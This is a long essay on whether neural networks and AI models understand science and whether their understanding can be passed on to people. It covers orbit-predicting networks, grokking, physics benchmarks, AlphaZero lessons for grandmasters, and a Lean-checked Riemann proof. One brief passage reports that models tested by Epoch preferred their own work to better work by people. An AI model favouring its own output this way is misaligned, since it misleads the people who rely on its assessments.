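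These results count against the network on both accounts of understanding. It failed what-if questions about the force, and it did not seem to use the quantities that determine the force. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five formulas may differ because the search program could combine only the masses and the distance, using a few simple operations. If the network relied on other quantities, no such formula would fit its answers well, and the program might return a different poor fit each time. The formulas are strong evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's law, but they are little help in working out what it does use.

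*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so neighbouring bins did not start with similar codes. Training only partly repaired this. In the trained network, the codes for points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. A network that cannot work out distances accurately is unlikely to correctly compute a force that depends on them.

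Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding small random errors so that the networks would learn to handle their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, the result was reversed, and the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse, where 1 is perfect.

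The reason lies in how a planet moves over a short time. Its next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, so its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts it inwards by 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that receives the two positions only has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of given mass.

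The networks that used ellipses made better predictions, because an error in one position matters less when 99 others help determine the curve. But Liu and colleagues hold that scientific understanding requires finding the mechanism that generates the data, not just fitting a curve to it. On their view, the networks that understood less would score higher on a test of predictions alone, just as LOOK-UP outscored EQUATION.

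A what-if question should distinguish the two kinds of network. Suppose an asteroid hits the planet and changes its speed. A network that uses the latest two positions should predict the new path almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would keep using positions from the old orbit. Neither could predict what would happen if the star were heavier, because every star in the simulation had the same gravitational pull.

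### Freeborn's account

Freeborn proposes a definition that is meant to apply equally to networks, people and groups. An agent has systematic understanding of a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The agent contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without merely memorizing examples of it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. In a network they include the rules that turn moves or positions into numbers and turn the network's numbers back into answers.
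4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

This account is model-based, and its fourth condition adds an ability. Freeborn calls it deliberately thin. It doesn't require consciousness or a model that represents causes correctly, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody intervened.

An examiner can check the second condition by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph, and seeing whether the answer stays right. The examiner also needs what-if questions, which change things that should matter.

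The clearest of Freeborn's four worked cases is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. Five hours after 110 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 110 + 5 = 115, which is 2 more than 113. Freeborn trained a small transformer on a random 60 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen pairs, much as LOOK-UP would. Its score on the unseen pairs barely changed for a long time as training continued, then rose sharply to nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A network that had only stored the training pairs would get the unseen ones right only by chance.

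Freeborn then examined the scores that the network assigned to each possible answer for every pair. Any table of numbers like this is a sum of regular waves. A table of memorized cases would normally need a broad mixture of waves, but this one consisted mainly of a few. In an earlier study of a similar network, Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out what such waves are for. Their network treated each number as a rotation. On a clock with 113 hours, going 110 hours forward is the same as going three hours back, and five hours forward from there is 2 o'clock. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers, the network can combine them using the identity

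cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Schoolchildren don't add this way, but the method works for every pair. Freeborn therefore credits the network with understanding, and defenders of either family of accounts could agree. Its understanding is very narrow. The clock always had 113 hours, so the network cannot work out what 110 + 5 would be on a clock with 120.

Freeborn doubts that most networks learn anything this tidy. The training in this case penalized large internal numbers, which favours simple solutions, and there was a simple rule to find. According to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often have real understanding, but it usually consists of many pieces that each work only locally. The pieces don't follow from a few general principles, and a small change to a question can change which piece applies. Some pieces depend on patterns that exist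 only in the training data. The systems' internal variables also tend to be tangled together and to differ from those a scientist would choose.

A 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues looked at how language models do arithmetic. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics," a collection of rules of thumb that each help with some sums, rather than a store of memorized sums or a general method of addition.

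The way networks are trained may make this common. Training improves a network in small steps and changes it little once the errors are small. A patchwork that answers nearly all the training questions therefore does about as well in training as a single principle, and is often easier to reach.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Freeborn's own four cases are mostly successes, and the failures come from other people's studies, many of them of older systems. Freeborn also deliberately postpones a full treatment of large language models, and points out that people are patchworks too. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and the skill she uses on Earth probably wouldn't work on the Moon.

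### What the newest models can do

We can infer little about a language model that has also trained on physics textbooks from a network that has learned only about orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the instructions did not say that the values were forces, so the models first had to work that out.

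Models have improved a great deal since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right specialty could do a typical one without AI in about a day or less. The team tested five AI agents (models with tools for writing and running programs) without hints. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

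| Agent's model | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than three dollars a problem. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because a second attempt could have produced a different result.

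Many of the problems are in effect what-if questions, in which the contributor changed a condition in a calculation from a published paper. One concerns the Page time, which is roughly when a black hole's radiation begins to carry information out. The published calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem asks for the answer in four dimensions. Adapting the calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM found the paper but didn't change its formulas, which hold only in five dimensions. GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly.

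Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem. It copied the starting values from a relevant paper, although the question specified different ones. Without web search, it used the right values.

Chandra and colleagues conclude from the small effect of web search that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. Memorization alone doesn't explain the scores, because the published formulas had to be adapted. GPT-6 Astra also can't always have been repeating the experts' own answers. The team at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with GPT-6 Astra's.

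On an ability-based account, this is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra, together with its tools, understands a good deal of theoretical physics. An examiner who got such results from a student would readily conclude that the student understood the subject. A defender of a model-based account would still want to know how GPT-6 Astra reached its answers, which a test of final answers cannot show. The test also didn't call for explanations, so it covers only part of what Barman and colleagues would require.

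No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Newton did something similar when he found a law behind Kepler's ellipses. But this problem also involves some play on the wording of the question, so the failure may not mean much.

Chandra and colleagues stress that calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a good question about it. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents that have to invent problems dwell on details physicists find uninteresting and are slow to switch to an easier problem when the first proves too hard.

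Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, has measured something close to understanding. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best of the models that attempted the group's own work averaged 65 per cent. The eleven tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

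Understanding a set of findings seems to include being able to pick out the key ones. Someone who can't tell which of twenty results matters has not fully grasped what they are about. But which results are key also depends on what readers already know and want to know, so a model might understand the subject but misjudge the audience. An examiner could check for this by asking the model which results would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently. If the model answered well but still wrote a poor summary, the likely fault would be its judgment of readers rather than its understanding of the subject.

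### Fractured or only different?

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts human understanding, which usually grows smoothly from beginner to expert, with what researchers call the "jagged intelligence" of AI systems. Models that can solve research problems in mathematics have also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Nguyen leaves open whether a machine's understanding must resemble ours or could take another sensible form.

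A system's understanding can look deficient because its internal variables are strange or because its performance is patchy. Freeborn includes both features in the hypothesis, but either can occur without the other. The network that adds on a clock has strange variables, yet its method works for every pair of numbers. A student who has memorized a separate recipe for each type of exam question uses familiar variables, but her understanding is fragmented.

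If understanding is relative to the subject, we should expect some systems to use variables that seem strange to us. Sines and cosines are a clumsy way for a person to add 110 and 5, but they suit a network that multiplies decimals easily and has no habit of counting. Their use shows that the network differs from us, but is not by itself evidence that it fails to understand.

Researchers can also mistake their own choice of description for disorder in the network. When Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs in the Othello network, they needed a fairly complicated probe. Nanda later showed that the network represents a square as "mine" or "theirs", depending on whose turn it is. Using those labels, the simplest kind of probe could read the board. They are arguably better labels than black and white, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players and can be stated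 once in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

But it must be possible for evidence to count against a system's understanding. Otherwise, every failure could count as a different kind of understanding, and even the taxi network would understand the streets.

Some of that evidence comes from where a system fails. A system with a different but unified understanding should fail where its variables stop applying, as the clock network does when the number of hours changes. One with a fractured understanding will also fail after changes that have nothing to do with the phenomenon, such as rewording a question or adding a digit to a number. An examiner can look for such failures without knowing anything about how the system works internally.

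Another test is to ask a system related questions and check whether its answers agree. The force on a planet determines how it moves, so an examiner can calculate an orbit from the forces a system predicts and compare it with the orbit the system predicts directly. Vafa and colleagues' network would fail badly. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, but the forces it predicted did not depend on distance, and planets subject to such forces would not follow those orbits. A system might pass even if it used quantities that no physicist has thought of, as long as its answers agreed.

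Researchers who can see inside a system can go further by altering its internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. If a variable stands for something in the world, changing it should change every answer that depends on that thing and no others. If the system is a patchwork, the change would alter some of those answers but not others.

It also helps to compare a system with more than one possible model of the phenomenon. Vafa and colleagues did this with their own Othello networks, which tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its board usually matched those on the real one. The network had kept roughly as much information about the position as it needed for its original task.

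Other results from the same study suggest that such a network may understand more than which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which player had more discs, a task not directly related to legal moves. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the first transformer something useful about the rest of the board, even though it did poorly on the researchers' main measure of whether it relied on the board.

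The test of related questions can be used on a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, even though nobody can yet trace all of its internal variables. An examiner could invent a law under which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, ask the model for the force on a planet in one conversation and the planet's path in another, and then calculate whether the two answers are consistent.

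## Can a machine's understanding be passed on to people?

Suppose an AI system passed such tests and understood something about gravity that no physicist does. Physicists would not come to understand it just by reading the system's conclusions. A teacher has passed on understanding only when the student can explain the phenomenon and answer new what-if questions about it herself.

### A teacher, a student and a referee

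In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They argue that it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to grasp where the predictions come from.

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new. Some had used a computer as a kind of microscope, to simulate things that no experiment could yet reveal. Others had used it as a muse, whose surprising results gave them ideas to work out. In both cases, people did the understanding. A computer might also understand something new by itself, but nobody in the survey had seen this happen. Krenn and colleagues therefore proposed two conditions for recognizing it, each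 of which they consider sufficient:

1. The machine can recognize the characteristic qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation, and can use them in a new context.
2. The machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

The first condition adapts de Regt's criterion for intelligible theories. The second comes from how scientists judge one another. They cannot observe a colleague's understanding directly, but if she can get others to understand her new idea, they conclude that she understands it.

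Krenn and colleagues turn this into a test with three participants. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell the quality of their explanations apart in various non-trivial cases, the teacher has scientific understanding. After a lesson on the tides, the referee might ask each what would happen if the Moon had half its mass, or how the tides would behave on a planet with two moons.

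Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They propose instead to test the student before and after the lessons, using different questions on the same material, and to test the teacher separately.

### Does understanding guarantee the ability to teach?

Krenn and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it to someone else. They write that this "should always be possible", even if the machine's understanding goes far beyond what human experts now know.

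This claim doesn't follow from their conditions. The second condition implies that if a machine can teach an expert, it understands the phenomenon. The stronger claim is the reverse, that if a machine understands the phenomenon, it can teach an expert, and that needs a separate argument. Similarly, swimming across the English Channel is enough to show that a person can swim, but most people who can swim couldn't do it.

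The difference matters when teaching fails. Suppose a system predicts the course of a disease very well and answers every what-if question correctly, but no doctor can learn anything from its explanations. The two conditions don't determine whether the system understands the disease. If understanding could always be passed on, repeated failures to teach doctors would be evidence that the system doesn't understand the disease.

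The second condition may not even be sufficient. Many readers have come to understand physics from a textbook, but the textbook understands nothing. Krenn and colleagues could reply that a book has no understanding of its own to transfer. But the condition is supposed to help an examiner find out whether a machine has any understanding, and on this reply she would have to establish that before she could apply it. The test with a referee avoids this problem because the referee also questions the teacher, and a book cannot answer questions that its author did not foresee.

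Because understanding depends on who understands, a machine may not always be able to pass its understanding of a phenomenon on to people. The machine's own representation may require more memory than people have, or concepts they lack, so giving it to them might teach them nothing.

But teachers usually look for a representation that suits the student rather than passing on their own. To teach what the network that adds on a clock with 113 hours can do, a teacher would tell the student to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is too large. She would not start with sines and cosines. Likewise, many physicists who struggled with matrix mechanics were comfortable with wave mechanics.

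The claim that transfer is always possible therefore means that, for everything a machine could understand, there is some representation that a human expert could use to explain it and answer much the same what-if questions as the machine. Subject-relativity doesn't refute this claim, since it means only that a particular representation may work for one subject and not for another. Krenn and colleagues don't prove the claim, but they suggest better ways of presenting results, such as three-dimensional displays and sounds that let people hear regularities in data. These would help with some phenomena, but nobody knows whether they would help with all.

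### Too much to take in

A machine's understanding can be hard to pass on simply because there is so much of it. Suppose an AI system explains a disease using 5,000 links between genes, proteins and symptoms. A doctor can understand any one of them, and if she studied ten a day she would finish in 500 days. But to work out the effect of one drug, she might have to consider several hundred links at once, and she couldn't keep them all in mind.

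She could draw a diagram, divide the work among colleagues, and use software to trace the consequences of a change. Methods like these extend the limits of time and memory, and most of modern science depends on them. A lesson that would be hopeless for one person without equipment may be feasible for a well-equipped team.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) describes computations so fast and complex that not even a group of people could in practice reproduce them. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant may also depend on the agent. For example, one mathematician may need a certain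 step to be convinced of a proof, while another finds that step too trivial to mention.

Humphreys thinks that such methods leave people in an "anthropocentric predicament", in which they have to understand and evaluate computational methods that surpass their own abilities. Philosophers used to assume that people do science, using tools fitted to human minds. The predicament arises in what Humphreys calls the hybrid scenario, where people and machines do science together and the representations they share have to suit both. Human limits would not matter in fully automated science, but people might not understand the results.

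Humphreys argues that what people can do in practice often matters more than what they could do in principle, since a weather forecast is useless if it takes longer to compute than the weather takes to arrive. The same applies to teaching, because nobody can gain understanding from a lesson that would take ten thousand years, even if a person with unlimited time could in principle follow any computation.

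However, opacity in Humphreys's sense is a property of the process that produces a result, and people may understand the phenomenon in some other way. Humphreys points out that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now require a simulation, the opacity would disappear. People also understand gases without following every atom, because they have the concepts of pressure and temperature.

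A suitable concept can thus help a student more than a larger memory would. If a few concepts summarized most of the 5,000 links, the doctor might understand the disease without learning every link, but only if she could form those concepts.

### Concepts that people might be unable to form

More time or better notes would not help a monkey understand electrons. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher McGinn calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. These limits differ between species, so a monkey may be able to grasp some things that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp some that a monkey cannot.

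A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, just as electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them. A mind may also recognize a problem without being able to solve it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It could see that the physical world needs explaining, but it would never find the explanation because it could not form the idea of an atom.

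McGinn argues that people are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience. We can't find that property by introspection, which reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A full theory of how brains produce experience would also explain the experiences of bats, which navigate by echoes. In McGinn's view, understanding that theory would require knowing what those experiences are like, and people cannot form concepts of experiences so unlike their own.

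If McGinn is right, a machine could understand how brains produce consciousness but never be able to teach us. This would be a clear exception to the word "always". But it is hard to show that a mind is closed to anything, and McGinn admits that our long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that McGinn and others confuse two limits when they claim that some problems will always be mysteries to us. People might be unable to develop an accurate theory of something, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, illustrates the second limit. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges.

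Mathematicians understand tesseracts quite well, judging by the what-if questions they can answer. For example, they can say that adding a fifth dimension would double the number of corners to 32, because each added dimension makes a copy of the figure and joins it to the original. So people may be able to learn about something from a machine even if they can't picture it.

Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn considers a single brain without equipment. Instruments let us detect ultraviolet light, which our eyes cannot see. Writing extends our memory, and mathematics extends what we can think about. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like an adding machine, which has fixed limits, while people with all their tools may be more like a general-purpose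 computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

In their best example, imaginary alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago might have reported that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so would never comprehend curved space-time or quantum physics. Human brains have changed little since then, but people developed these theories, and physicists even acquire some feel for them. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often tell what sort of result to expect before doing a detailed calculation, which is the ability de Regt's criterion requires.

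Boudry and colleagues conclude that people's progress in understanding is more likely to become slower and more expensive than to reach a point where it has to stop, and there need not be such a point. Anyone who says that people will never understand something must show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring us closer.

This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who says "never", but someone who says "always" would similarly have to show that some combination of tools will work for everything a machine could understand. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that. They allow that some theories may eventually be beyond everybody, and that scientific progress could outpace human comprehension.

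The history of science is also weaker evidence about whether people can learn from machines than it first appears. People thought of relativity and quantum mechanics, so at least one human mind could form the necessary concepts. When a concept first arises in a machine, there is no guarantee that any human mind can form it. It might be as easy to learn as relativity, or much harder.

Relying on tools creates another difficulty, because transfer becomes trivial if the student's tools include the AI system that teaches her. A doctor who passes every question on to the system will give its answers, but she won't have learned anything from it. To test whether she has learned, an examiner should let her keep her notes, diagrams and ordinary software, but take away the AI system.

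### New ideas in quantum optics

Physicists have already learned new ideas from computers. In quantum optics, they arrange lasers, crystals, mirrors and detectors to control photons, the particles of light. They often want to produce entanglement, in which several photons share a single quantum state. It is hard to tell by intuition which arrangement will do this, so physicists began using programs to search for one.

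Krenn and colleagues describe a search that found an arrangement with much more entanglement than anyone expected. The physicists worked out why, and so discovered a new way to produce entanglement, which they can now use without any computation.

A later program, Theseus, made this kind of discovery easier. According to *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020), scientists can quickly interpret its designs. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, rather than as a list of parts on an optical table. In a simple version, each point stands for a path that leads to a detector, and a line between two points stands for a source that can send one photon down each of their paths.

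Suppose there are four detectors, A, B, C and D, and four sources, which join A to B, C to D, A to C and B to D. All four detectors can each receive one photon in two ways:

| Sources that produce a pair | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0.1 |
| A–C and B–D | −0.1 |

An amplitude is a number that physicists square to get a probability. When nothing reveals which sources produced the photons, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Here the sum is zero because of interference, so the four detectors never register one photon each at the same time. Anyone who can read the graph can also predict the effect of switching off the source that joins B to D. Only one way for the four detectors to fire together would remain, and nothing would cancel its amplitude, so they would fire together about 1 per cent of the time (0.1² = 0.01).

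According to Krenn and colleagues, Theseus solved an open problem about how to produce certain states useful for quantum computing. Its solution contained a new interference effect, which physicists could understand from the graph and apply elsewhere. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes a successor to Theseus that uses the same kind of graph, and mentions other concepts that came purely from automated design, including a general way of constructing quantum gates from photons. *esQueranto* (2026) reports that laboratories have since built several computer-designed experiments.

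The physicists probably did not acquire this understanding from the program. Krenn and colleagues note that the program did not explain the effect in terms of quantum theory, and they would not have been sure that it understood even if it had applied the effect to other cases. The physicists may have been the first to understand the effect, in which case the program had no understanding to pass on. People can evidently learn a new idea from a machine that doesn't understand it, much as a biologist can learn from a microscope. So a student's progress is poor evidence that the teacher understands, unless someone also tests the teacher.

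### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An experiment with chess came closer to a lesson. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts were found in the program's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

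AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another, there is often an underlying reason, and that the reason shows up as a pattern in the network's activity. They represented each candidate concept by a list of weights, v, which gives every position a score:

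score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the numbers that make up the network's activity for that position. The preferred continuation had to score higher than the rejected ones at every step. (If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, it had to score lower.) Among all the lists that met this requirement, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most of the weights to zero and so leave out irrelevant information.

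The following example has only three numbers per position, whereas the layer that the researchers used most has 16,384.

| Continuation | Activity after the first move | Activity after the second move |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Rejected | 1, 6, 2 | 1, 3, 1 |

With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the preferred continuation scores 2 after the first move and 3 after the second, while the rejected one scores 1 both times. The second and third numbers alone cannot give the preferred continuation the higher score both times, because each is lower for that continuation after the first move and higher after the second.

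To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also looked for parts of the network whose activity might reflect something in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. They compared the network's activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity for the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activity varied in. In the layer they used most, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. These counts are at best a rough guide to the number of concepts in each set of games.

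The method produced many candidate concepts, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version's choices in some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

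The student improved much more when it trained on positions chosen for the concept. After brief training on a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The researchers used a second filter to check for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

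The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four new concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen moves and some of its calculations shown. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

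| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move. The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did the same on three, and did worse on two.

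In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which justified what looks like a waste of time. White could later give up the queen, valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still have the better game. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing after that exchange. A player who sees this can name the right move and also answer a what-if question about the position.

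Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it has clear weaknesses. There were only four players, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The lessons may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, rather than teaching them particular concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters look for unusual ideas all the time. They compared the student network's progress with what it learned from random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. If other grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions and improved just as much, the particular concepts would probably not explain the gains.

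It is also unclear what the players learned. They explained individual moves well. One said that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared an unusual pawn advance. But the researchers admit that the examples of a concept may have no obvious common feature, and that any description in words may oversimplify it. The players gained something closer to an ability to recognize good moves than to a principle they could write down. They could apply it to new positions, which is part of understanding, but they might not know how to explain it to someone else.

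AlphaZero was hardly a teacher in Krenn and colleagues' sense either, because it shared the teaching with the researchers. It supplied the moves and calculations, while they found the concepts, chose the examples and planned the lessons. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would let them ask their own what-if questions.

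### Concepts that nobody selected for teaching

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, says that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this at most for the kind of concept that the grandmasters studied. If a publisher tested a thousand recipes on trainee chefs, kept the 17 that they learned most easily, and found that home cooks could manage most of those, the publisher would still know very little about the other 983.

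The chess study selected concepts less directly. The researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to a network, then found that people could learn most of the ones they tried. This result was not guaranteed, so it is some evidence that people can often learn what a network learns easily from a few examples. However, the student network was an earlier version of its teacher with the same structure, while a grandmaster's brain is very different from both.

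The researchers didn't try to teach anybody the 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts that they discarded, so people might still be able to learn them. They discarded a concept if they couldn't find a student that lacked it and could learn it from examples. Some of the discarded concepts may have been too familiar, and others may have applied to only one position. The method also missed some concepts entirely, because it could find only those that a simple weighted sum can represent.

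The physicists who used Theseus made the program express every design in a form that people could read, rather than picking out the learnable ideas afterwards. AlphaZero's lessons also relied on common ground, since the grandmasters already knew the board, the rules and most of the concepts that the new ones combined. A system that analysed proteins or financial markets using quantities that nobody had named might have much less in common with the people learning from it.

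These successes show that people can learn something new from a machine's internal concepts, but not that they can learn all of them. Schut and colleagues could get better evidence by choosing some of AlphaZero's concepts at random, including ones their filters rejected, and teaching them to grandmasters in the same way. If the players learned these just as well, there would be more reason to expect that they could learn the rest. If they did not, the researchers would have to try lessons with more examples, more time or explanations in words to tell whether the concepts were beyond the players or the teaching was bad.

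## What is missing when an AI proof is correct but nobody understands it?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within a day, other mathematicians had confirmed by computer that the proof was correct. But nobody, including Alpöge, could fully explain why it worked.

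### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below one million. Gauss's formula predicts about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is 129 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for any x above a few thousand the error is less than

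√x × log x ÷ 8π

where log is the natural logarithm. For a million, this limit is about 550. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out much larger errors for very large numbers.

Bernhard Riemann, who posed the hypothesis in 1859, stated it in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other zeros have a real part of ½. Each one adds a ripple to the error in Gauss's estimate, and the larger its real part, the faster the ripple grows with x. A single zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push the error over the limit.

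### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k, and takes two of them, k + k and m + m. Their sum, (k + k) + (m + m), can be rearranged as (k + m) + (k + m), which has the required form. Her proof has to justify each step of the rearrangement, and Lean's kernel will reject it if any step doesn't follow.

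But the kernel can't check whether her definition matches what people mean by "even". If she had mistakenly written k + k + k, the kernel would have accepted almost the same proof, but the result would have been about multiples of three.

People therefore have to read the definitions and the final theorem themselves. That was fairly easy in this case, because Alpöge's code proves a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

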